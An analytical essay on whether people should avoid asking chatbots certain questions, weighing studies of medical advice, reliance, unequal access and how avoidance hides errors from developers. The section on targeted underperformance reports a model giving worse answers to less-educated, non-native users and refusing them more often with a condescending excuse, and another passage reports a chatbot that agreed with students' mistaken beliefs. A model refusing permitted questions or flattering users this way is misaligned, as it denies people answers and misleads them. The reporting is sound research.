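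Students failed 46 times after ignoring right, relevant advice and 13 times after following wrong advice. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on AI too much. But ChatGPT gave right, relevant advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had many more chances to ignore useful advice than to follow wrong advice. They ignored the advice and failed in 22% of the cases where it was right and relevant, and followed it and failed in 23% of the cases where it was wrong. Overall, they followed 62% of the right, relevant advice and 54% of the wrong advice, which suggests they had trouble telling the two apart.

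Ignoring correct advice probably harmed these students less than the 46 failures suggest. Students who followed it got the quiz question right 50% of the time, compared with 43% for those who ignored it. If the second group had done as well as the first, they would have got about 40 questions right instead of 35. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the students who ignored the advice may have differed from the others in other ways.

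Correct advice helped so little partly because ChatGPT answered whatever the student typed, which was often only one step of the problem. For example, two students asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and ChatGPT gave both the correct one. One then submitted the correct answer, 100/293, but the other submitted 100/20, apparently because they had left the temperature in Celsius.

The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o assigned most of them, and it agreed with human experts on a little over 85% of the cases they checked. Students who followed advice labelled wrong got 57% of their answers right, more than those who followed advice labelled right. Some of the advice labelled wrong may still have contained a usable method, since one wrong message was enough to mark a whole conversation as wrong.

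Avoidance in the strict sense is only a small part of this study. Of the 216 students assigned to use the chatbot, 34 never consulted it, and 87 of the other 182 did so for only one problem, although students saw three on average. Nobody can grade the advice they would have received, but ChatGPT gave correct and relevant advice in two-thirds of the actual conversations, so many of them probably missed some good advice. Judging by their classmates' results, that advice would not have raised their scores much. The model is now three years old, and a current one would probably give correct advice more often, but students would still need to apply it.

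### What doctors miss

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results, which complicate the assumption behind most advice about medical questions that a doctor is much more likely than a chatbot to be right.

The hardest test cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians got 22% right unaided and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

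MAI-DxO works quite differently from a chatbot answering a single question. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese feature, explains that one model plays five doctors with separate jobs:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises it as evidence comes in.
- Another chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that would separate the candidates.
- A third argues against the leading diagnosis and points out symptoms that it fails to explain.
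- The remaining two watch the cost of tests and review the work.

In one case, a patient had suffered months of falls and leg weakness, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test to check for scurvy, and the test confirmed it.

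A person typing at home does not have the five roles or the blood test. In the simulation, the system could ask for missing facts and get reliable answers. A person at home might describe the falls and the weak legs but leave out the operation, because it seems unrelated to walking. Even if a chatbot listed scurvy as a possible cause, it could only suggest the test, which a doctor would still have to order.

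The comparison with doctors also has limits. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this hard, and that the study did not include them. The physicians who took part did not see real patients. A correct diagnosis is only one step towards recovery, and the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

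The gap of 47 percentage points on the hardest cases is therefore a poor estimate of what a patient loses by not asking ChatGPT. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, so some of the system's ability probably carries over to ordinary chatbots. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But in the scurvy case, GPT-5 missed a diagnosis that the full system found.

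The physicians' scores matter more for judging avoidance rules, because they suggest that a generalist facing a rare disease may be an unreliable fallback. A patient whose symptoms remain unexplained after two appointments could reasonably ask a chatbot for possibilities and raise them at a third, which a rule against asking at all would prevent. A wrong suggestion might lead to an unnecessary blood test, while a right one could end months of falls.

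### When the fallback is to wait

OpenAI found that seven in ten health chats take place outside clinic hours, but this does not show that people turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is closed. A clinic that opens from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 72 of the 112 hours a week that a typical person is awake, or 64% of them. People who asked at a steady rate throughout their waking hours would produce nearly the same figure.

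Timing still matters, because "ask your doctor" often means waiting until morning or until Monday. Waiting does almost no harm when the question is about a mild rash. Some questions can't wait, and for those the harm from not asking a chatbot depends on what the person does instead.

The same chatbot answers can help or harm a group of people, depending on what they would have done without them. Suppose 100 people have a symptom that needs treatment tonight, and a chatbot would tell 80 of them to get help and wrongly reassure the other 20. If everyone follows its advice, 80 people get treated. That is 30 more than if only 50 would have sought help without the chatbot, but 10 fewer than if 90 would have.

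In this example, asking helps when the chatbot sends a larger share of seriously ill people for treatment than would have gone without it. A full account would also include the healthy people it sends to hospital. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures which group its users resemble. That would take a survey asking users what they would otherwise have done, and their answers may be wrong.

Many people who gave up chatbots would use web search instead, which is available at any hour. The physicians in Microsoft's study got 14 more cases in every hundred right when they could use textbooks and search. Their medical training helped them choose what to look up and judge what they found, so a layperson might gain less. Even with that training, the physicians got almost two-thirds of the hardest cases wrong.

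### The work of deciding and checking

People who use chatbots without trusting them completely have to manage them, which takes effort that usage statistics don't capture. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, call this effort invisible labour. They interviewed 36 graduate students at one American university between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, and 35 had come across made-up content.

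The researchers describe a cycle in which a failure alerts the user to a risk, and the user finds a way to reduce it and then a reason to accept whatever risk remains. The next failure starts the cycle again. Thirty-one students checked answers against sources other than a language model, and 12 compared the answers of several models. Twenty-two had given up using AI for particular tasks. Thirty-five limited what they used AI for, although some of these limits protected their privacy or skills and were unrelated to errors.

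Avoidance rules save people the work of checking answers, but someone still has to decide whether each question falls under a rule, which Viana and colleagues also count as work. One student asked how to sterilise laboratory frogs, and the model recommended ethanol, which would have killed them. The researchers distinguish such harmful advice, which makes users wonder whether they should have asked at all, from an ordinary made-up fact, which gives them a reason to check the next answer.

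Sometimes the decision was easy because the students had tried the alternative and knew it was good. One stopped using AI to find research papers because it kept inventing them, and sorting the real ones from the fakes would take "as much time or more" than an ordinary search. Another spent two hours trying to get a model to write code for a data problem, then learned to do it from documentation and videos in half an hour.

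The second student had also relied on AI for so long that they had forgotten how to set up a basic data table. Doing the task alone preserves the skill, which is a benefit of avoidance that the error rate doesn't measure. The student later combined their effort to cut back with new laboratory rules that banned AI for entering data and writing text. The rules brought some fear and stigma, but they made it easier to stick to limits that the student had been enforcing alone. A fixed rule can therefore make it easier to decide when to use AI, provided the rule is clear enough to apply without much thought.

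People can still break their own limits on AI use under pressure. One student who normally did not use AI for brainstorming did so once, when stressed, depressed and out of time. Exhaustion makes people most tempted to use a chatbot when they are least able to check its answers.

Viana and colleagues argue that people may keep using a tool they distrust because they fear falling behind, so continued use does not prove satisfaction. That fits many of the interviews, but one student also said that AI saved hours of tedious work a day. The researchers did not time any of this work, so they can't show how much of the saved time went to checking. The participants were volunteers from a single university, where people judge them by their writing, so they have more reason to worry about these problems than someone looking for a recipe.

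### When is it reasonable to ignore advice?

Computer security experts faced the same problem long before chatbots. They told people to choose strong passwords, inspect web addresses and heed browser warnings, and people mostly didn't. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley argued that ignoring the advice was rational because following it would have burdened users more than the attacks did.

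Herley's test compares what advice costs each user with the average harm it prevents. Advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user a year. Even advice that prevented every attack would save time overall only if it took each user less than one second a day, because everyone would have to follow it but only one in a hundred would have been a victim.

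Real advice failed this test by a wide margin. Herley estimated that 0.37% of people a year fell for phishing, in which a fake website steals a password. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per person a year. Spending one minute a day inspecting web addresses would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Browser warnings about security certificates did even worse, because Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm.

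Herley thinks security experts were wrong to describe the worst case when users cared about the average. If one person in a thousand suffers a harm each year, a warning that describes the victim's loss makes the average user's loss sound a thousand times larger than it is. Experts also treated people's time as free. At twice the minimum wage, an hour from each of the 180 million American adults then online was worth $2.6 billion.

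Much of this applies to lists of questions not to ask a chatbot. Komando describes a man on an involuntary psychiatric hold, which is close to the worst case, and gives no estimate of how often such cases occur. The advice also accumulates. Herley notes that the people who could withdraw old security advice gain nothing by doing so, which may help explain why warnings about chatbots' arithmetic have continued after the problem went away.

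A rough calculation shows that a broad rule could take far more time than it saves. Suppose someone has one health question a week and spends 15 extra minutes each time to ask a pharmacist instead of a chatbot. That takes 13 hours a year. If wrong answers would otherwise have made one person in a hundred lose ten hours a year, the average loss is again six minutes, and the rule takes 130 times as much time as it saves. People who ignored it would be behaving as sensibly as Herley's computer users.

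The comparison is imperfect. Banks refunded almost all the money that customers lost to online fraud, so those customers had little reason to protect it, but a refund can't replace a lost kidney. Careful computer users also give up only time, while people who avoid a chatbot give up its right answers too. For AI advice, Herley's test therefore has to weigh more on both sides, because people give up more by following the advice and the possible harm is greater.

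Herley also trusts users' experience, on the grounds that people notice when ignoring a warning does them no harm. This works for common, minor problems, but people learn almost nothing about rare ones from experience. If a habit has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone each year, they have a 99.9% chance of surviving ten years of it. If the risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99%. A person who has followed a chatbot's medical advice for ten years without trouble can't tell which of these risks they have been running.

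### Rare harms that cannot be undone

The best reply to Herley applies the same test to a much larger harm. If people lose little by following a rule and the harm is death or permanent injury, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify the rule.

At Herley's wage of $14.50 an hour, the 13 hours a year spent on the weekly trip to the pharmacist cost $188.50 per person. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the rule is worth its cost if it prevents at least one death a year for every 53,000 people who follow it. Among 40 million people, roughly the number who ask ChatGPT about health each day, that is about 750 deaths a year.

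Under a narrower rule, people could ask whatever they like but would never swallow a new substance or change a dose without checking with a pharmacist. If the rule applied twice a year, it would cost $7.25 per person a year. To justify that cost, it would need to prevent only 29 deaths a year among the same 40 million people.

| Rule | Extra time per person per year | Deaths it must prevent per 40 million people |
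|---|---|---|
| Take every health question to a pharmacist | 13 hours | About 750 |
| Check with a pharmacist before taking a new substance or changing a dose | 30 minutes | 29 |

The narrower rule needs only one twenty-sixth of the benefit whatever value is assigned to a death, because that value changes both figures in the same proportion. The rule would also have stopped the man who ate sodium bromide, while still letting him ask about salt.

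A crude rule like this can still be worth having. Most people who checked a dose would learn that the chatbot had been right, and would gain only reassurance. But they can't safely check only the answers that look suspicious, because a dangerous answer may look just like a safe one. A tired or frightened person may also be able to follow a fixed rule when they could not weigh up the risks.

Another reason for caution is that some mistakes can't be undone. If the delay does no harm, waiting for the pharmacist is safer, because the person can still take the medicine tomorrow but can't go back after swallowing the wrong thing. With chest pain, delay is the main danger, so a good rule there is to call an ambulance without checking first.

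A problem with the reply is that the deaths in the table are net figures, so any deaths the rule causes count against it. If some people hear "ask a pharmacist", can't reach one and stop taking a medicine they need, the rule could do more harm than good. Valuing lives more highly would then strengthen the case against the rule.

The other weakness is that anybody can defend almost any rule by imagining a bad enough outcome. A chatbot's mistake about a ladder, a mushroom or a car's brakes could also kill someone. Each warning might pass the test by itself, but people have limited attention. Herley found that the US government's computer emergency team alone offered 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text. He therefore wanted experts to estimate how often each harm occurs and to rank their advice by importance. Komando's advice to consult a doctor or pharmacist is one of ten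 items, with nothing to show that it matters more than the others.

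## Which users does self-restriction protect, and which does it leave exposed?

Skill, education, language and money can affect whether a person hears about an avoidance rule, recognises the questions it covers, resists asking them and has a better fallback. Modest differences at these steps multiply. If the steps are independent, someone with an 80% chance of completing each of the first three avoids asking the chatbot about half of the covered questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), while someone with a 50% chance at each avoids only one in eight.

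### Who asks, and how cautiously?

Nobody seems to know who reads the consumer lists, but surveys give some idea of who asks chatbots about health. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* reports on a survey of 574 people with an average age of 58, of whom 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once. People with inadequate health literacy, meaning trouble finding and understanding health information, had 2.36 times the odds of having done so. For example, if 60% of people with adequate health literacy had used it, about 78% of otherwise similar people with inadequate health literacy would have.

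People with graduate degrees also had 2.57 times the odds of having asked, compared with people whose education ended after high school. The rule "don't ask ChatGPT about your health" would therefore often apply to two very different groups. Someone with a graduate degree may be trying out a new tool and have a doctor to call, while someone who struggles with medical leaflets may be using ChatGPT because it explains things more simply. The survey doesn't test either explanation, and it counts one idle question the same as a daily habit.

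Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university where about a third of students are the first in their family to attend. These first-generation students reported relying on AI more heavily for their writing than other students did. Hossain thinks they use it to make up for academic help that other students can get more easily. If so, first-generation students would find it harder to follow a rule against asking, and would lose more by following it. About 13% of the students surveyed declined to use AI for ethical reasons, so a warning about accuracy would make no difference to them.

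People who ask chatbots about their health don't always check the answers. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed the advice and only 12 said they had cross-checked it, so at least 18 must have followed it without checking. Chatbot users still followed what they found less often than users of search engines and health websites did, but they also checked it less often.

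None of these surveys measured harm. People who use chatbots more have more chances to be misled, but the surveys don't show that they are misled more often, and they may also get better at asking questions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of existing research, found the same weakness in studies of whether people would use chatbots for self-diagnosis or follow their advice, because those studies relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

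Studies of chatbots' answers have a different gap in that they measure errors but not the consequences for users. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 the kind of incomplete questions that people ask when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both marked only 31% of 94 answers as correct, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone received a wrong diagnosis or put off treatment as a result.

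### Seeing what kind of question it is

A rule against asking chatbots medical questions works best for people who already know enough medicine to see when it applies. Someone with a sore calf after a long flight might ask a chatbot for stretches, thinking it is a question about exercise. A nurse would recognise a possible blood clot and know the question was medical without checking a list.

The same knowledge also helps people ask questions well. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's raw complaint and the clear case a model needs the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot user may have to work out alone which details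 matter, such as a flight they took.

Teaching may narrow this difference, since people without graduate-level computer science training seemed to gain more from Stringham and colleagues' lesson.

### What happened when the public asked

The best test of chatbots against what people would ordinarily use instead is a trial led by University of Oxford researchers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home. Each person dealt with up to two of ten scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice.

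Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios contained irrelevant details about diet, habits and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. The trial therefore compares using chatbots with what many people would do if they followed a rule to avoid them.

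Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right care | With a person: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The people who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care.

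Using another source instead of the chatbot would have helped people who wanted to know what was wrong, but it would have made no measurable difference to people deciding whether to go to hospital. In an emergency, choosing the right care matters more than knowing what is wrong, and participants overall chose correctly only 43% of the time. With or without a chatbot, they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

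On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone but in 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 percentage points. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. Advice to "give the chatbot more detail" could help with the first drop, but the second was larger.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms. People also chose badly among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

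Some failures had little to do with the user's skill. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite answer.

Three limits of the trial matter here. Participants imagined the symptoms, and someone in real pain might take more care or be too frightened to. The main results are averages over everyone, so they don't show whether less educated people did worse than others. The team collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models were more than a year old when the results came out in February 2026 and are now more than two years old. Current models would probably do better when tested without users,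 but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. In 2024, the models performed almost perfectly without users but did not help the people who used them.

### Have later trials found the same?

A Chinese trial comes closest to repeating the British one. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, describes a study that enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. The study used written medical cases to compare an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. Its results would show whether the finding holds in another language and where the alternative is a different health service.

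Google researchers have tested part of the explanation with real illnesses. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions chosen by the chatbot before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

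The chatbot versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let users lead, counting an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. It made little difference whether the questions came from a standard set. The higher accuracy supports the idea that chatbots do badly with the public partly because people don't know what to mention. It also suggests that people might not need to learn how to write a good medical question, which would help those who can't.

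However, Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it or did next, so their result is relevant to the first of the losses in the British trial but not to the larger one. They could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people (9%) who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. The accuracy figures therefore largely leave out people who couldn't see a doctor, for whom the chatbot might matter most.

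The team checked whether Fitbit users were a special case. In a separate panel of 1,509 people from the general American population, the chatbot's list included the reported diagnosis 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% among the Fitbit users. The illnesses in the two groups differed considerably, so the five-point gap is weak evidence about whether the kind of user affected the result.

### Does expertise protect people?

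If people fail because they can't supply the right facts or judge the replies, trained people should do better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which half of 68 medical students had help from a language model. Those students picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.

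The students worked on different problems from Bean and colleagues' British participants, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to training. Still, these students would have got many fewer right answers if they had followed the advice "don't ask a chatbot medical questions". The British participants wouldn't have lost any on average, since they did no better with a chatbot than without one.

Professional training does not make people safe, though. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 46 licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each answered 16 questions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A rule exempting professionals because they can judge for themselves would have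 left these physicians open to those errors.

Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. Effective praise is specific and mentions the pupil's effort, so "good job" doesn't count. Everyone first took a short lesson on these criteria. They then judged some examples alone and others with advice from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time.

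The researchers displayed the advice in four ways, with and without explanations. Averaged over all four, the results were:

| Measure | Trained tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 69.6% | 79.6% |

The tutors rejected wrong advice more often than the lay participants did, but they also rejected correct advice more often. Because four-fifths of the advice was correct, they lost more right answers by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. If these rates stayed the same, the lay participants would do better whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A person who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 80% and beaten both groups.

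Chen and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little and novices relying too much. But the tutors were no better than the lay participants at judging praise on their own, so the study doesn't really compare people with different levels of knowledge. It may show what happens when people believe they are experts but aren't much better than anyone else. That interpretation is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence and the groups differed in age, with averages of 22 and 39.

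The last row also makes the effect of bad advice look larger than it was. On the examples where the AI gave wrong advice, both groups made errors about half the time even when working alone. The advice raised the tutors' error rate by about 18 percentage points and the lay participants' by about 26.

Students who knew their subject were better at accepting good advice. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems in Python. A chatbot offered correct advice on eight and deliberately flawed advice on six. Beforehand, the students rated their knowledge of programming, their confidence, their AI literacy and how much they enjoyed thinking problems through.

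| What students reported beforehand | Correlation with appropriate reliance | Correlation with underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Programming literacy | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| Confidence in programming | 0.33 | −0.31 |

Appropriate reliance here means taking good advice and rejecting bad advice. A correlation of 0.37 is moderate and accounts for about 14% of the variation between students. The students rated their own knowledge, so the figures may partly reflect how they see themselves.

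None of these traits was significantly related to overreliance. Students who knew more programming rejected good advice less often, but Pitts and colleagues found no sign that they accepted bad advice less often. Expertise therefore seems to help people use a chatbot's good advice more than it protects them from its errors. With only 50 students, though, any correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have reached statistical significance.

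AI literacy wasn't significantly related to overreliance or underreliance either. The students had rated their own understanding of AI's principles, risks and uses, and that understanding apparently helped them less than knowing Python. If the same is true elsewhere, a general course on how chatbots work won't do much for someone who can't judge a legal or medical answer. They would need to know some law or medicine, or have somebody to ask.

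The students who accepted the most bad advice also tended to trust the chatbot most after the task (a correlation of 0.44) and to be most satisfied with it. Such users have no reason to adopt a rule against asking, because they think the chatbot is working well.

Beginners can get worse help from a chatbot without knowing it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning worked on fixing faulty programs with two chatbots, one that agreed with their mistaken beliefs and one that corrected them. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and corrected fewer of their misconceptions, yet 71% said they had noticed no difference. The experiment included no experts, so it can't show that beginners are easier to mislead than experts.

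### When the answer depends on who is asking

All these comparisons assume that everyone who asks the same question gets an equally good answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested that assumption in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They put 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3. Some covered school science and others tested common misconceptions. They placed a short biography of an invented user before each question, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin.

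On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. The differences on the science questions were smaller and not always significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who had little education and weren't native speakers. Country made much less difference for highly educated users, although Claude did worse for those from Iran.

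Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it told the user that the terms seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to guess and possibly mislead them. The refusal looked like responsible abstention, and the user would have had no way to find out that Claude had given other users the right answer to the same question.

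A refusal like this has the same effect as an avoidance rule the user never chose. The user has to look elsewhere, and people with little schooling in a second language may have only poor alternatives. On some of the refused subjects, such as female health and drugs, a wrong guess or no answer could be dangerous.

This evidence is about models, not real people. The researchers had a language model write many of the biographies, and they acknowledge that these can be caricatures. Few users introduce themselves with a life story, but chatbots can now retain details from earlier conversations, so a person's education or first language may be available to the model without being repeated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the three models several times. A new test would need current models, real conversations and languages other than English, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested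 only English.

If the pattern does persist, a model's average error rate will understate how often some users get wrong answers, as it does for some kinds of question. Those users may then choose the chatbot over a better alternative.

### Better models and better fallbacks cost money

Companies usually give paying customers more access to their strongest models. Kelly and colleagues found that small models can be far less reliable than large ones, even on easy tasks. Access to professional help is also uneven. Breda and colleagues describe clinical expertise as episodic and scarce worldwide. In the survey of older adults, 93% got health information from licensed professionals, but 70% of the sample had a degree.

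People may have one of these two kinds of access without the other, and an avoidance rule affects them differently depending on which they have. Suppose a strong paid model gets 3% of questions about mixing two medicines wrong, a weaker free model 12%, a pharmacist 1%, and a person using web search 8%. The table gives the change in errors per 100 questions if the person avoids the chatbot.

| Model the person has | Can reach a pharmacist | Has only web search |
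|---|---|---|
| Strong paid model | 2 fewer errors | 5 more errors |
| Weaker free model | 11 fewer errors | 4 fewer errors |

The rule helps most when someone has a weak model and a good pharmacist. It harms someone who has a strong model and nobody to ask, and that person makes more errors the more closely they follow it. Avoidance therefore doesn't always hurt people with less money. In this example, a person with a free account and only a search engine is right to avoid the chatbot.

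That person is still the worst off. Even after making the best choice available, they get 8 wrong answers in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for anyone who can reach a pharmacist. A stronger free model or a pharmacist who answers the phone in the evening could close that gap, but better advice about what to ask can't.

Free alternatives to chatbots can also be good. The control group in the British trial was told to use ordinary sources, and it had the free NHS website, which covers common illnesses in plain English, a language all the participants spoke. In a country without a similar website, the control group might have done worse, and the comparison with chatbots could have come out differently.

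A language barrier can make both chatbots and the alternatives less useful. Microsoft's Copilot works best in English, so a Ukrainian speaker may get worse answers from it, but they may also struggle with an English-language website or a pharmacist who speaks no Ukrainian. Whether they should avoid the chatbot depends on which of these sources the language barrier affects more.

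## Can avoidance hide a model's failures from the people who build and test it?

When people stop asking a chatbot the questions it gets wrong, its developer stops seeing the wrong answers. Suppose users ask a model 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and it gets 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong. That is 18 + 30 = 48 errors in 1,000 questions, or 4.8%. If users then learn to avoid 80 of the hard questions, the model makes 18 errors on the easy questions and 6 on the remaining 20 hard ones. Its error rate falls to 2.6% (24 errors in 920 questions), even though the model has not changed.

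The error rate in use is an average over every kind of question people ask:

error rate in use = sum of (share of questions of each kind × error rate on that kind)

Avoidance changes the share of each kind of question that users ask, but not the model's error rate on each kind. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes a sum of this form from software engineering and concludes that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. On this view, 2.6% is the correct error rate for people who follow the avoidance rule, but it is misleading as a measure of the model. A newcomer who doesn't know the rule still faces an error rate of 4.8%, and a developer might credit a software update with an improvement that came from users avoiding certain questions.

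Avoidance can also change what a developer decides to fix. At first, hard questions account for 30 of the 48 errors, so they are the obvious place to start. Once users avoid hard questions, those questions account for only 6 of the 24 errors, so the easy questions look more urgent.

A developer who tracked hard questions separately would still see a 30% error rate on them, unless users were good at predicting the model's mistakes. If the 80 questions users dropped included 28 of the 30 that the model would have got wrong, it would get only two of the remaining 20 wrong, and its error rate on hard questions would appear to be 10%.

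A failure can do harm even when nobody encounters it. In the example, people avoid the hard questions because the model fails on them, but they still need 80 answers and have to get them elsewhere. This makes the avoided failures different from software faults that rarely cause trouble. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes trouble every five years would prevent 0.2, so a developer with limited time should leave the 5,000-year faults alone.

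### Ratings and complaints

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Few people do, and unhappy users are more likely to. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a system for which ratings put the share of good answers at 34%, when the estimated true share was 83%. This bias makes a model look worse than it is. Avoidance has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

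Morandi and Viswanathan correct the ratings by estimating quality for each topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, rated or not. In tests with simulated ratings, their best version was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. The method can't correct for avoidance, because the weights come from the questions people still ask. In the example, a perfect correction would give an error rate of 2.6%, not 4.8%.

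Training on user feedback could make the problem last. If people have stopped asking 80 of the 100 hard questions, a developer who trains the next model on rated conversations loses about four-fifths of the examples that could teach it to answer them. The model might then keep failing on those questions, and people would keep avoiding them. This is plausible, but no study seems to have shown it happening with a real chatbot.

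Complaints are incomplete in a different way. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model sorted the reported problems into seven categories. Reliability, which includes false facts, inconsistent answers and misunderstood requests, accounted for 58% of the reports, compared with 6% for safety, 4% for privacy and 1% for the difficulty of explaining a chatbot's decisions. Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report what they can easily notice in daily use.

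Some reports also depend on expert knowledge. One person complained that ChatGPT had suggested turning off a browser security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger. A beginner who followed the same advice would not have known to report it until something went wrong.

The 58% is a share of complaints, not an error rate, because nobody knows how many answers drew no complaint. If a subject attracts few complaints, the chatbot may handle it well or people may have stopped asking about it. Complaints may also fail to reach anyone who can act on them. In the Reddit communities that Li and colleagues studied, users of Gemini, Claude and Mistral said their feedback and support emails had gone unanswered. The study probably under-represents older people and those who don't speak English, who may have different problems.

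### What recorded conversations catch

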